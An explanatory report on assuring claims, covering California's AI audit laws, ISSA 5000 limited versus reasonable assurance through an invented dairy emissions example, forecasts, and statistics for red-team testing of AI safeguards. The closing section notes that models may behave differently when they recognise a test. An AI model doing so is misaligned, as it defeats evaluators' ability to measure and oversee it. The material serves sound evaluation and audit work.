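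AB 1405 is stricter about who may do the work. Nobody may offer, sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" in California without registering from 1 January 2029, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Since California already requires large frontier developers to follow their published safety frameworks, an audit of whether a developer kept to its release procedure would probably be covered. A simple rerun of the biology test might not be covered, in which case the evaluator would not have to register.

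Registered auditors must describe their methods and name the standards they use. They may not audit their own work. They also may not assign someone to audit a former employer for 12 months if that person had significant responsibility there for the subject of the audit. Team members must have the necessary skills between them, which allows joint teams of accountants and engineers.

An earlier draft also barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for a year after the audit. The final text only forbids individuals from seeking or accepting such a job while they are working on the audit. Evaluators could therefore apply to the developer they audited as soon as the audit ends, which seems a serious weakness in a field where developers are attractive employers.

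Each audit report must set out its scope, results and limitations, including any gaps in the auditor's access or evidence. The law does not require the report to state a level of assurance. Licensed accountants meet the reporting and independence requirements by following their own professional standards, which provide for both a full examination and a lighter review. For the same kind of audit, readers may therefore get a stated level of assurance from an accountant but only a description of the work from a technical evaluator.

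The agency can remove an auditor from the register or refer a case to the Attorney General. If it finds that a licensed accountant has broken the law, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates. Registration does not mean that the state recommends the auditor, and the agency must say so on its website.

### When the audited company pays

The brewer chooses and pays its assurer, and AI developers would usually do the same. An assurer that finds a serious error may help the report's readers but annoy the client, who decides whether to hire it again.

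Both California laws allow the company to pay for its own assurance. SB 813 lets a verification organisation charge reasonable market rates, but the fee may not depend on the result. Under AB 1405, reasonable pay for an audit is not in itself a conflict of interest. These rules prohibit an open bonus for a clean report, but they don't prevent a developer from hiring someone else the following year. In the EU, one large online platform has already replaced an auditor that had criticised it.

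IESBA relies partly on disclosure. Under its strictest independence rules, if a listed company or other public interest entity does not disclose certain information about the assurer's fees, the assurer must. An investor who sees that the assurer earns a great deal from the company could then treat the assurer's conclusions with more caution.

An evaluator can depend on a developer even if it receives no fee. METR investigated an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which OpenAI's agents had taken part. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a news article reproduced by the California State Senate, reports that the work used about $400,000 of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free. METR examined the evidence with a model from the same family that had taken part in the attack. Companies normally give auditors free access to their records, so free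 model access alone does not show that METR's findings were biased. But an investigator that cannot afford the work without the company's help will find it harder to insist on looking further, and using the company's own model to examine the evidence adds another possible source of error.

Pollution audits provide good evidence that the usual arrangement, in which a company chooses and pays its own auditor, can produce false reports. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, describes a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants normally hired their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly selected group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other teams repeat some of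 the measurements. Auditors in this group were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution.

Because the researchers changed several things at once, the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from the central fund alone. Assigning auditors at random would also be harder in AI, where few organisations can test the most capable models and some may already work for a competitor. Repeating measurements would be easier to adopt. A regulator could have a second evaluator rerun a random selection of the tests behind a published claim, using the same model version and conditions, and fund this through a charge on all developers.

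## Doing the work: what is checked at each level

Most of ISSA 5000's requirements apply at both levels. Where the work differs, the standard sets two versions of a paragraph side by side, with L after the paragraph number for limited assurance and R for reasonable assurance. Some R paragraphs have no L version. Assurers who want to read one level at a time can use the IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Extracts for Limited Assurance and Reasonable Assurance Engagements*, although only the full standard is authoritative.

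A second invented company shows how these differences affect what an assurer finds. A dairy group with 20 sites reports emissions of 100,000 tonnes for the year, but the true figure is 106,000. One site, a milk powder plant, sent head office its gas use for January to April only. The total therefore includes 3,000 tonnes for the plant instead of 9,000, and nobody at head office noticed.

### Deciding how large an error matters

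Before testing anything, the assurer sets materiality, the size at which an error would affect readers' decisions. For a number, this can be a percentage of the reported total or of a related benchmark, but ISSA 5000 does not prescribe the percentage. If the dairy's assurer chooses 5 per cent, materiality is 5,000 tonnes at either level of assurance, so the missing 6,000 tonnes are material.

Materiality can differ between disclosures. For example, readers are likely to tolerate a larger error in a figure for ordinary waste than in one for radioactive waste. A small error can also be material because of its consequences. Suppose the dairy group has to pay a carbon tax once it emits more than 102,000 tonnes. An error of 3,000 tonnes would then be material, although it is well below 5,000, because it would hide that the group owes the tax. For written disclosures, the assurer considers factors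 such as how many people are affected, how severe the effect is, and whether the tone of the text or the scale of a graph is misleading.

Some reporting rules require a company to consider both how sustainability issues affect its finances and how its activities affect people and the environment. If the two views lead to different amounts, the assurer ordinarily uses the lower one.

For numbers, the assurer must also set performance materiality, a working limit that allows for small errors adding up. Suppose the assurer checked each of the 20 sites separately and ignored every error below 5,000 tonnes. Four sites could each report 2,000 tonnes too little, making the group total 8,000 tonnes too low. With a limit of 1,500 tonnes per site, the assurer would follow up all four errors. The more parts the assurer divides a figure into, the lower this limit ordinarily has to be. If the assurer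 tests the group total as a single number, performance materiality equals materiality, which is 5,000 tonnes for the dairy.

Both limits can change during the engagement. The assurer would have to revise materiality, and perhaps its planned tests, if the group sold half its plants partway through or if the assurer learned something that would have led it to choose a different amount at the start.

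### Risks to a disclosure and risks to an assertion

The assurer next works out where material errors are most likely. Paragraphs 103L and 122L require it to do this for each disclosure, such as the dairy's emissions total. Under paragraphs 103R and 122R, the assurer must assess the risks for each assertion within a disclosure.

An assertion is a claim a company makes, often implicitly, when it publishes information. By reporting 100,000 tonnes, the dairy group implies that the figure includes all 20 sites and all twelve months, that the emissions are its own, and that it used the right conversion factors. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants edition of the standard lists seven types of assertion. The assurer may word them differently if it still covers everything in the list.

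| Assertion | What could be wrong at the dairy |
| --- | --- |
| Occurrence and existence | The group reports a river clean-up that never happened. |
| Responsibility | The clean-up happened, but a neighbouring company did it. |
| Completeness | A site's return leaves out eight months of gas use. |
| Accuracy and valuation | Staff multiply gas use by the factor for a different fuel. |
| Cutoff | December's gas use appears in the following year's figures. |
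| Presentation, classification and understandability | Good results appear in large coloured type and bad ones in a footnote. |
| Consistency | The group changes its method and does not explain why. |

In a limited engagement, the dairy's assurer might conclude that the emissions total carries a moderate risk because staff enter the data by hand. In a reasonable engagement, the assurer has to consider separately whether the data could be incomplete, inaccurate or in the wrong year. It may then find that completeness is the main risk, because each site sends its own return and nobody checks that every month is included. It would therefore look to tests for missing data. Assurers doing limited work may also use these categories, known as assertions, but they don't have to.

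At both levels, the assurer considers how likely a misstatement is and how large it could be. An unlikely error with very large effects can rank as a higher risk than a likely one that would always be small. The assurer needs more persuasive evidence where the risk is higher.

The risk assessment also takes less work in a limited assurance engagement. The assurer doesn't need to understand the company as deeply and can learn much of what is needed by asking questions, whereas for reasonable assurance, questions alone are ordinarily not enough to assess the risks for each assertion. At both levels, the team must discuss how error or fraud could affect the disclosures and ask people at the company whether they know of any fraud.

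If the assurer judges that the risk for a disclosure is already acceptable, it need not plan further tests. But for reasonable assurance, paragraph 140R requires the assurer to consider substantive procedures, meaning tests of the reported information itself, for every disclosure it regards as material, however low the assessed risk. The standard-setters restricted this requirement to reasonable assurance at their September 2024 meeting, according to XRB's *NZAuASB Board Meeting Agenda* (2024), a set of papers from New Zealand's standard-setter.

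The restriction gives assurers a lot of freedom at the limited level. An assurer could judge that the dairy's injury figures carry an acceptable risk and do little more than check them against the company's records, even if investors care a great deal about injuries. Even paragraph 140R is fairly mild, since an assurer may consider further tests and decide against them.

### Asking about controls or checking them

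A company's controls are the checks it runs on its own data. Under paragraph 113L, the assurer learns about them through inquiry, which means asking people. Paragraph 113R also requires other procedures, such as watching staff at work or inspecting documents.

Suppose staff at the dairy's head office say that their software rejects any site return with missing months. In a limited assurance engagement, the assurer does not have to examine this control unless it plans to test it, so it may learn only what staff told it. In a reasonable assurance engagement, the assurer would probably identify the control as relevant to the risk of incomplete data. It would then have to evaluate the control's design and confirm, by more than asking staff, that the group uses it. If the assurer entered a trial return with eight months missing, it might find that the software only displays a warning that the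 user can dismiss.

The levels differ in a similar way when the assurer looks at how the company runs its reporting as a whole:

- The assurer must understand the control environment, meaning the attitudes and oversight on which the other controls depend, at both levels. At the reasonable level it must also evaluate whether management has created a culture of honesty and whether weaknesses at the top undermine everything else.
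- Many companies assess for themselves where their reporting could go wrong. An assurer doing limited work needs to understand only the results, for example a list of ten risks. For reasonable assurance, it must also find out how the company drew up the list and evaluate whether the process suits the company.
- The same applies to the company's monitoring of its controls. The assurer can look at the findings alone in a limited engagement, but at the reasonable level must evaluate the monitoring as well.

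At both levels, the assurer must understand how data get from their source to the published report, and evaluate whether the company's information system properly supports the reporting. For the dairy, this would include how the sites collect gas readings and how head office adds them up.

### Tests of controls

Confirming that a control exists doesn't show whether it worked all year. An assurer that wants to rely on a control must test it, and the rules for these tests are the same for limited and reasonable assurance. The assurer must find out how the company applied the control, how consistently it did so, and who or what applied it. Inquiry alone is not enough, so even in a limited engagement the assurer cannot skip other tests merely because a manager has described a good control.

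The assurer can sometimes use test results from earlier years. If a control has not changed in any relevant way, the assurer must test it at least every third engagement, and must test some controls in each engagement. The assurer must test a control again this year if it has changed in a relevant way or if the risk is close to the top of the range.

Under paragraph 137, if other tests turn up errors, the assurer must consider whether the controls have failed, but finding no errors is not evidence that the controls work. For example, the dairy's other 19 sites may have sent complete returns simply because their managers are careful.

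According to IAASB guidance, tests of controls can save time at either level but may be less common in limited engagements. For reasonable assurance, the assurer must test controls over any risk that substantive procedures alone cannot adequately address. Such a risk could arise if meters feed their readings directly into a program and leave no separate record for the assurer to check.

### When managers can bypass the controls

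Controls offer little protection against a senior manager who can overrule them. Suppose the dairy's directors receive a bonus if emissions stay at or below 100,000 tonnes, and one of them lowers a site's figure after the site has sent it in. The reported total can then be wrong even if the software worked and the site manager and head-office reviewer did their jobs properly.

Under paragraph 123R, an assurer giving reasonable assurance must always treat this possibility, known as management override, as a fraud risk near the top of the range. The standard explains that the risk exists in every company and that nobody can predict how managers might do it. Paragraph 150R requires the assurer to test the adjustments management made while preparing the report and to ask the staff involved about unusual activity. The assurer must also decide whether it needs to do more, such as searching the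 system logs for overrides.

Limited assurance has no such automatic rule. The assurer must ask management about material adjustments and consider whether the answers call for more work. In the bonus example, the assurer might put the question to the director who changed the figure.

An assurer doing limited work must still include fraud in its risk assessment, and if it finds or suspects any, it must understand what happened and how it could affect the report. But the risk of missing fraud is higher than in a reasonable assurance engagement, as the standard's guidance acknowledges.

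The assurer needs to change the engagement as a whole, rather than a single test, in three situations: suspected fraud, serious weaknesses in the control environment, and risks that affect the entire report. This overall response might include assigning more experienced staff, visiting more sites or choosing some tests that the company could not predict.

### Testing the details

Substantive procedures take two forms. Tests of detail examine individual items, such as an invoice, a meter or a calculation. Analytical procedures compare a reported figure with what the assurer would expect from other data.

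Paragraph 139R requires substantive procedures for every risk near the top of the range. Paragraph 141R also requires the assurer to consider asking outsiders for confirmation. At the dairy, the assurer could ask the gas supplier how much gas it delivered to each site. Neither requirement has a counterpart for limited assurance, but the assurer must still respond to the risks it has identified.

According to the IAASB, ISSA 5000 doesn't specifically require tests of detail at either level. An assurer might recalculate emissions from fuel use, match recorded mileage with the odometers on company lorries, count stocks of material, or have coal samples analysed independently. In a limited assurance engagement, it may select fewer items or visit fewer sites. It may also rely on analytical procedures alone where reasonable assurance would call for tests of detail as well.

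If the dairy's assurer picks 5 of the 20 sites at random, it has a 25 per cent chance of including the powder plant, compared with 60 per cent if it picks 12. It can do better than random selection by choosing sites according to risk, and a powder plant that reports surprisingly low emissions should be a high priority.

### How many invoices to test

The following arithmetic shows how sample size affects the chance of finding an error. Suppose 5 per cent of the invoice entries in a large data set are wrong. The chance that one randomly chosen entry is correct is 0.95, so the chance that *n* entries are all correct is 0.95 multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of finding at least one error is therefore:

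1 − 0.95ⁿ

This is about 71 per cent with 24 invoices and just over 95 per cent with 59. The table gives the smallest sample that reaches each target, and includes a case where errors are rarer.

| Share of entries that are wrong | Sample for a 70% chance of finding one | Sample for a 95% chance of finding one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 24 | 59 |
| 1% | 120 | 299 |

These percentages are illustrative, since neither level has a percentage attached, and ISSA 5000 sets no sample sizes. Under its guidance, an assurer may accept more sampling risk in a limited engagement, meaning a higher risk that the sample leads to a different conclusion than testing everything would.

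The formula also assumes that the assurer chooses entries at random and recognises any error in them. After finding an error, the assurer has to use the sample to estimate the error in the whole data set. If the sampled entries understate emissions by 2 per cent overall, the simplest projection for a total of 100,000 tonnes is an understatement of about 2,000 tonnes.

A sample from the wrong source can miss an error. At the dairy, the eight missing months are not in head office's spreadsheet. An assurer that picks entries from the spreadsheet and compares them with invoices could check 59 entries, or all of them, and find nothing wrong. To test completeness, it has to start from another source, such as the supplier's list of bills, and check whether each bill appears in the spreadsheet. An assurer that has assessed risks for each assertion is more likely to realise this before it draws the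 sample.

### Testing estimates

The group cannot measure some figures directly. The dairy's cooling systems, for example, leak small amounts of refrigerant, a gas with a strong warming effect. The group estimates the loss by assuming that each system leaks 5 per cent of its gas a year.

Under paragraph 146L, the assurer evaluates whether management followed the criteria, whether the method is appropriate and consistently applied, and whether any changes are justified. It must then consider whether it needs to do more work. If the criteria allow a standard leakage rate and the group used the same method last year, the assurer might do nothing further.

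Paragraph 146R requires at least one further kind of evidence. The assurer can do any of the following:

- Test how management made the estimate, including the assumptions and data. Service records might show that engineers refilled the systems with 12 per cent of their gas, which would make 5 per cent hard to defend.
- Make its own estimate or range and compare management's figure with it. Every amount within the range must be reasonable and have enough evidence behind it.
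- Use events that happened before it signed the report, such as a leak test in January that measured the actual loss.

The main practical difference is that paragraph 146L does not specifically require the assurer to test the assumptions or data. A limited engagement could therefore miss a bad assumption in an accepted method, although the assurer may still use the R procedures. The same paragraphs cover forward-looking information, which raises further problems.

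### Comparing the total with an expectation

An assurer can often check a total with less work by predicting it than by going through the invoices. Last year the dairy group made 490,000 tonnes of products and produced 98,000 tonnes of emissions, or 0.2 tonnes per tonne of product. This year it made 520,000 tonnes of products, so at the same rate its emissions should be 104,000 tonnes.

The group reported 100,000 tonnes. The difference of 4,000 is below the materiality of 5,000, so the assurer asks no more questions and does not find the 6,000-tonne error.

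A slightly more careful assurer might remember that drying milk into powder takes much more heat than bottling it. Last year's rate was 0.5 tonnes of emissions per tonne of powder and 0.1 per tonne of everything else. Powder made up a larger share of output this year.

| Basis for the expectation | Output (tonnes) | Rate | Expected emissions (tonnes) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All products together | 520,000 | 0.2 | 104,000 |
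| Milk powder | 137,500 | 0.5 | 68,750 |
| Other products | 382,500 | 0.1 | 38,250 |
| Powder and other products, added together | 520,000 | | 107,000 |

The reported total is now 7,000 tonnes below the expectation, more than the 5,000-tonne difference the assurer would accept. True emissions were 106,000 tonnes, so neither prediction is exactly right, but the second is close enough to reveal the understatement. With an expectation of 104,000, the assurer would have accepted any figure from 99,000 to 109,000, and so an understatement of up to 7,000 tonnes. An expectation of 107,000 reduces that maximum to 4,000 tonnes.

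The assurer could also predict each site's emissions. The powder plant made 18,000 tonnes of powder, so it should have emitted about 9,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, but it reported 3,000. The gap is four times the limit of 1,500 tonnes per site, so the assurer knows to investigate that plant.

Paragraph 143R requires an expectation precise enough to identify possible material misstatements. An assurer giving reasonable assurance would struggle to defend a single rate for products whose actual rates differ by a factor of five. For limited assurance, paragraph 143L requires an expectation but does not say how precise it must be. The guidance says the expectation may concern only the direction of a trend, and the assurer may use regional rather than site data, or monthly rather than weekly data. The dairy made more products than last year and reported slightly higher emissions, so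 an assurer that looked only at the direction would have found nothing odd.

An assurer doing limited assurance can use the better prediction. In the IAASB guide's example of limited assurance, the assurer predicts a company's water use from its production, precisely enough to identify a potential material misstatement in the disclosure. Splitting the dairy's output into powder and other products would take little work and would determine whether the assurer notices the error.

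### Following up when something looks wrong

Suppose the assurer uses the expectation of 107,000 tonnes and asks management about the difference. Management replies that the group installed more efficient boilers.

For limited assurance, paragraph 144L requires the assurer to consider management's explanation and decide whether more work is necessary. For reasonable assurance, paragraph 144R requires the assurer to obtain evidence for the explanation and carry out any other necessary procedures. The IAASB's water example shows how small the difference can be in practice. Management explains that water use fell because the company fixed leaks and installed low-flow fittings. An assurer giving limited assurance may decide to inspect the repair invoices. One giving reasonable assurance must obtain further evidence, and may inspect the water bills as well. The bills are better evidence because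 a repair invoice shows that someone fixed a leak, but not how much water the repair saved.

At the dairy, the assurer asks for the purchase records for the boilers. The boilers went to two small sites that together emitted only 2,500 tonnes last year, so they cannot explain a 7,000-tonne gap.

Paragraph 148L now applies. An assurer giving limited assurance must keep investigating if it learns of something that makes it believe the information may be materially misstated. It can stop only when it concludes that a material misstatement is unlikely or determines that there is one. The IAASB notes that this is sometimes called a "deep dive". The assurer compares emissions per tonne of product at all 20 sites, sees that the powder plant's figure is far from the others, and asks for its gas bills. The bills cover twelve months, but the plant's data cover only four.

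The extra work can be as thorough as any in a reasonable assurance engagement if the assurer judges that the problem calls for it. But it concentrates on the suspicious matter and does not turn the whole engagement into reasonable assurance. Under the broader rule for reasonable assurance in paragraph 147R, an assurer that finds evidence against its original risk assessment must revise the assessment where necessary and gather enough further evidence to support its opinion. For the dairy, that assurer would want to know whether other sites had also sent incomplete returns.

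An assurer doing limited work must also consider the other sites. At both levels, if the type of error suggests there could be more, and that together they could be material, the assurer must determine whether it needs to change its approach.

The two levels therefore differ more in how likely the assurer is to notice a problem than in what it must do after noticing one. An odd ratio may trigger the duty to investigate, as may a site visit on which the assurer sees a source of emissions missing from the figures. The assurer that expected 104,000 tonnes never comes under that duty, so it could give a clean limited conclusion on a total that is 6,000 tonnes too low without breaking a specific rule on analytical procedures.

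### Adding up the sites and the errors

Both levels of assurance require some checks on how the company assembles its report. The assurer must agree or reconcile the published information with the underlying records (paragraphs 149L and 149R). For a group, the assurer must also determine that the company has included every entity the criteria require, and examine whether management's choices in combining the data suggest bias (paragraphs 151L and 151R).

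If the brewer's forgotten site belonged to a separate subsidiary, these rules would require even an assurer giving limited assurance to check whether the subsidiary was in the total. Following the rules would not have revealed the dairy's error, because all 20 sites are in the spreadsheet and the published total matches it.

The rules for dealing with errors are also the same at both levels. The assurer lists every misstatement except those that are clearly trivial, meaning a completely different, smaller order of magnitude than a material one. It reports the list to management and asks management to correct the errors. When the dairy replaces 3,000 with 9,000, the assurer must check the correction and whether any material misstatements remain.

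If management refuses to correct an error, the assurer asks why and considers the reasons. It then decides whether the uncorrected errors are material, alone or together. Opposite errors in the emissions total might cancel out because they concern the same matter and use the same unit, but an overstatement of water use could not offset an understatement of emissions.

Sometimes the assurer cannot get enough evidence to resolve a question, for example because the powder plant has lost its bills and the supplier will not help. The assurer cannot treat the question as resolved just because the engagement provides only limited assurance, and the missing evidence may affect the conclusion it can give.

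### The differences side by side

The table sets out the main differences in the order of ISSA 5000, with the paragraph numbers in brackets.

| Step | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Materiality (98–101) | Set it by readers' needs | Same |
| Risk assessment (103, 122) | For each disclosure | For each assertion within a disclosure |
| Understanding the company's controls (113–116) | Ask staff; learn the results of the company's risk assessment and monitoring | Ask, and use other procedures; also evaluate the processes behind the results |
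| Individual controls (119R, 120) | Examine only those the assurer plans to test | Identify the relevant ones, evaluate their design and confirm that the company uses them |
| Management override (123R, 150R) | No automatic assumption | Always treat as a high fraud risk; test adjustments |
| Tests of controls (132–138) | Same rules, but probably less common | Compulsory where substantive procedures alone are not enough |
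| Substantive procedures (139R–141R) | Choose procedures that respond to the assessed risks | Required for the highest risks; consider for every material disclosure |
| Analytical procedures (143–144) | Expectation may concern only a trend; ask about differences and consider the answers | Expectation precise enough to identify possible material errors; obtain evidence for the answers |
| Estimates (146) | Evaluate the method and any changes | Also test the estimate, make an independent one or use later events |
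| Signs of a problem (147R, 148L) | Investigate until the matter is settled | Revise the risk assessment if necessary and gather enough evidence for an opinion |
| Adjustments to the report (149) | Ask management about material ones | Obtain evidence about material ones |
| Errors found (153–160) | List, report and evaluate them | Same |

### What the two levels cost

Accounting firms describe the difference in effort mostly in general terms. According to BDO's *What distinguishes limited from reasonable assurance?*, limited assurance typically costs less and takes less work from both the assurer and the company's management. KPMG typically sees smaller samples and less extensive testing in limited engagements than in reasonable ones. Its research on the FTSE 100, an index of the largest companies on the London Stock Exchange, found that 88 per cent of the companies with assurance on environmental,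 social and governance information had it only at the limited level. Lower cost may be one reason, but the companies' records may also not have been ready for reasonable assurance.

A cost-benefit analysis by EFRAG, the body that drafts the EU's sustainability reporting standards, estimates that a year's limited assurance on a sustainability report costs 20 to 30 per cent of the average cost of assurance on a company's financial accounts, according to Greenomy, a vendor in the sustainability reporting market. Because the comparison is with financial accounts, it does not show how much more the same company would pay for reasonable assurance on its sustainability report. A figure in hours would be more useful, since fees also depend on competition and on how much the assurance firm wants the client.

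Even good averages would not predict the cost of a particular engagement. In the sampling example, the assurer must check about two and a half times as many invoices for a 95 per cent chance as for a 70 per cent chance, but invoices are only part of the work. The assurer has to plan, understand the company and write a report at either level. A limited engagement can also become much more expensive if the assurer finds something suspicious, because under paragraph 148L it cannot stop when the budget runs out.

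For AI developers, the available cost figures are forecasts. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates $300,000 to $600,000 for the lightest of its four proposed audit levels and $1 million or more for the second. The top two could cost several million dollars a year. The paper attaches "very high uncertainty" to these estimates. Its levels differ in the auditor's access as well as in the amount of work.

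Fees and hours would in any case show only how much work assurers do. Regulators' inspections could show whether that work is good enough, but regulators have had little opportunity to inspect work under ISSA 5000 because it has not yet taken effect. When they do inspect it, they should look closely at the expectations assurers set in limited engagements. At the dairy, an inspector who checked only whether the assurer had followed up every unusual difference would find nothing to criticise. The inspector would also have to ask why the assurer used one emissions rate for both milk and milk powder.

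## Assuring statements about the future

After correcting its emissions to 106,000 tonnes, the dairy group promises to halve them to 53,000 tonnes by 2035. An assurer can check the current figure against gas bills, but the bills for 2035 don't exist yet, so it cannot tell readers that the group will emit 53,000 tonnes that year. It can still test whether the group's assumptions have support and its data are sound, and whether the group applied its method as described and disclosed the uncertainty in its report.

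### Forecasts, projections, scenarios and targets

The IAASB distinguishes forward-looking information from estimates. An estimate usually concerns the present or the past, such as the refrigerant that leaked last year. Forward-looking information concerns events that may never happen, and the IAASB's guide lists several kinds:

- A forecast uses the assumptions that the company considers most likely.
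- A projection uses hypothetical assumptions, to show what would happen if they came true.
- A scenario combines a forecast with projections.
- A target is a goal for the future, and a commitment is an obligation to meet in the future.

The assurer may consider whether a forecast's assumptions about what is likely are unreasonable, but for hypothetical assumptions it considers whether they fit the purpose of the information. Suppose the dairy group reports that a carbon tax of €200 a tonne would cost it €10.6 million in 2035. The assurer can check the multiplication (53,000 tonnes × €200) and whether €200 is a sensible figure for testing how the group would cope with strict climate policy. A clean conclusion would not mean that such a tax is likely.

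The guidance in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants edition of ISSA 5000 states that the assurer need not obtain evidence or reach a conclusion about whether the company will achieve its strategies, targets and other intentions.

### The work at each level

Paragraphs 146L and 146R, which cover estimates such as the refrigerant leaks, also apply to forward-looking information. In a limited assurance engagement, the assurer again looks mainly at the method, so it might accept the group's assumption about the 2035 electricity grid without finding out where the number came from.

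For reasonable assurance, the assurer could check the refrigerant estimate against a leak test in January. Events before it signs the report provide little evidence about a target nine years away, so for the target it would have to test management's assumptions and data or develop its own figure or range.

The guidance for reasonable assurance also suggests reading board minutes to see whether management intends to follow the strategy and can do so. The assurer can consider whether the information is clearly unrealistic and, according to the IAASB guide, may also look at how accurate the company's past forecasts were. At both levels of assurance, the assurer must ask management to state in writing whether it believes its significant assumptions are appropriate. This statement makes management answerable for the assumptions but is weak evidence that they are right.

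### A 2035 target, line by line

The dairy group's plan, in this invented example, adds up as follows.

| Item | Tonnes a year |
| --- | --- |
| Current emissions | 106,000 |
| Growth in production | +10,000 |
| Electric heating instead of gas boilers | −45,000 |
| Energy efficiency | −12,000 |
| Refrigerants with a weaker warming effect | −6,000 |
| Emissions in 2035 | 53,000 |

The largest item depends on how much the electricity grid emits. The gas boilers now emit 54,000 tonnes a year, and the equipment replacing them would use 180 million kilowatt-hours of electricity. The group assumes that the grid will emit 50 grams per kilowatt-hour in 2035, which gives 9,000 tonnes and a saving of 45,000. If the grid emits 100 grams, the new equipment would account for 18,000 tonnes and the group's total would be 62,000.

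Under ISSA 5000's guidance, an assumption is significant if a reasonable variation in it would materially affect the result. The grid assumption qualifies because it can change the total by 9,000 tonnes, which is more than the 5,000 tonnes the assurer set as materiality for the current year.

The table shows what an assurer could test in a thorough examination of the plan. A limited assurance engagement might include only some of these tests.

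| Part of the plan | What the assurer can test | What stays untested |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting figure | Gas bills, site returns and the correction for the powder plant | Nothing about the future |
| Intention | Board minutes and approved budgets | Whether later boards keep to the plan |
| New heating | Engineering designs, suppliers' quotes and available funds | Whether the group installs it on time and it performs as designed |
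| Grid emissions | The source of the 50 grams, and the alternatives the group rejected | What the grid will emit in 2035 |
| Growth in production | Consistency with the sales plan given to the group's bank | Future demand for milk powder |
| Calculation | Formulas, units and arithmetic | Effects that the method leaves out |
| Uncertainty | Whether the report explains how much depends on the grid | Which outcome will occur |

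The assurer must also assess the assumptions together. Suppose credible estimates range from 50 to 100 grams for grid emissions, from 10,000 to 14,000 tonnes for the effect of growth, and from 9,000 to 12,000 tonnes for the efficiency savings. The group chose the most favourable value in each range. With the least favourable values, emissions in 2035 would be 69,000 tonnes, 30 per cent above the target. Under paragraph 179, the assurer must evaluate whether management's judgements indicate bias, even if each one is reasonable on its own.

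If the assurer develops its own range of 53,000 to 69,000 tonnes, the group's figure is just inside it. A more uncertain future widens the range, which makes it easier for a company's figure to fit. Paragraph 146R partly offsets this by requiring an assurer that develops a range to obtain evidence about how the company describes the uncertainty. A group that published only "53,000 tonnes by 2035" could have a problem because it did not describe the uncertainty, even if its arithmetic was correct.

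### The disclaimer in the report

According to XRB, when the IAASB finalised ISSA 5000 in September 2024, it added text to the assurance report to clarify that the assurer does not assure the outcome of forward-looking information. Paragraph 190(g) requires the report to describe any significant inherent limitations in a separate section, whether or not management has disclosed them.

The standard prescribes no fixed wording for this section, but its guidance suggests what to say in different cases. For a forecast of a single figure, the assurer may state that actual results are likely to differ, possibly by a material amount, because events often do not happen as expected. For a range, the assurer may warn that the result could fall outside it. For projections, scenario analyses and transition plans, the assurer may explain that the information rests partly on hypothetical assumptions and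 caution readers against using it for any purpose other than the stated one.

A disclaimer that the future is uncertain does not excuse the assurer from gathering evidence. If the group cannot show where the 50-gram figure came from, and the assurer can find no other support for it, the assurer has to qualify its conclusion, decline to give one or withdraw. The disclaimer would not solve this problem, because the missing evidence concerns something the group did when it wrote the plan.

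### Financial forecasts under ISAE 3400

Investors also ask for assurance on profit forecasts. The IAASB (2021) has a separate standard for prospective financial information, ISAE 3400, which was previously called ISA 810. A sample report in *Engagements to examine and report on prospective financial information* (2023) shows how an assurer can divide its conclusion on a forecast:

- On the assumptions, the assurer states that nothing has come to its attention that causes it to believe they do not provide a reasonable basis for the forecast.
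- On the preparation, it gives a positive opinion that the company properly prepared the forecast on the basis of those assumptions.

Australia's standard, the AUASB's *ASAE 3450 Assurance Engagements involving Corporate Fundraisings and/or Prospective Financial Information* (2022), makes a similar division. Assurers may give either level of assurance on historical financial information, but the AUASB permits limited assurance for the assumptions behind prospective information.

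ISSA 5000 sets no such limit. An assurer can give one reasonable assurance opinion on a whole sustainability report, including the 2035 target and the assumptions behind it. The assurer may give different levels of assurance for different parts, but does not have to separate a plan's arithmetic from its assumptions. The divided conclusion seems better for readers because, in the dairy's case, it would give them a firm opinion on the calculation and a more cautious statement about the grid, where most of the doubt lies.

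### From a test result to a forecast of harm

AI developers' claims can also mix facts about the past with statements about the future. Claim C was that a model does not reach capability threshold T, and claim D was that the risk of catastrophe from deploying it over the next year is low. Suppose a developer tests claim C with the invented rule from earlier. Under that rule, novices using the model may complete at most ten percentage points more of a laboratory task than novices using only 2021 tools. In the trial, they complete four points more.

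The four-point difference is a past test result, so an assurer can check it much as it checks the dairy's current emissions, by examining who took part, how the testers scored the work and whether the developer left out any results. The assurer also has to consider chance, because with few participants a measured difference of four points might be compatible with a true difference of twelve. The rule should therefore specify whether the measured difference or the upper end of its margin of error must stay within ten points.

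The developer has to infer from the trial that the model will give novices little help after its release. Real users may have more time, work in teams, combine the model with other tools or find better ways to prompt it. An assurer can test the developer's reasons for thinking that the trial covers such users, but cannot observe all of these users in advance.

Claim D forecasts harm, so it needs further assumptions about how many people will try to cause a catastrophe, what else they would need, and whether anyone would stop them. The developer could have measured the four points perfectly and still be badly wrong about those assumptions.

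### What 300 clean trials can show

For some dangers, what matters is how often a safeguard fails. Suppose a developer makes 300 attempts to get dangerous biological instructions from a model, and the safeguards block every one. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95 per cent upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

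p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

After 300 trials without a failure, the developer can say at 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 0.99 per cent. It would need about 30,000 trials without a failure to support a bound of 1 in 10,000. If a model's many users make a million such attempts in a year, 10,000 would succeed at a failure rate of 1 per cent, and 100 would still succeed at a rate of 1 in 10,000.

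The trials must be independent. If the developer ran 30 different prompts ten times each, and every prompt always produced the same result, it would have only 30 independent trials, and the bound would be 9.5 per cent.

Tests must also resemble real use. Suppose 2 per cent of real requests are in a language that the tests left out, and the safeguards fail on half of those requests. The overall failure rate is then at least 1 per cent, even if 30,000 trials in other languages produced no failures and seemed to support an upper bound of 1 in 10,000. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

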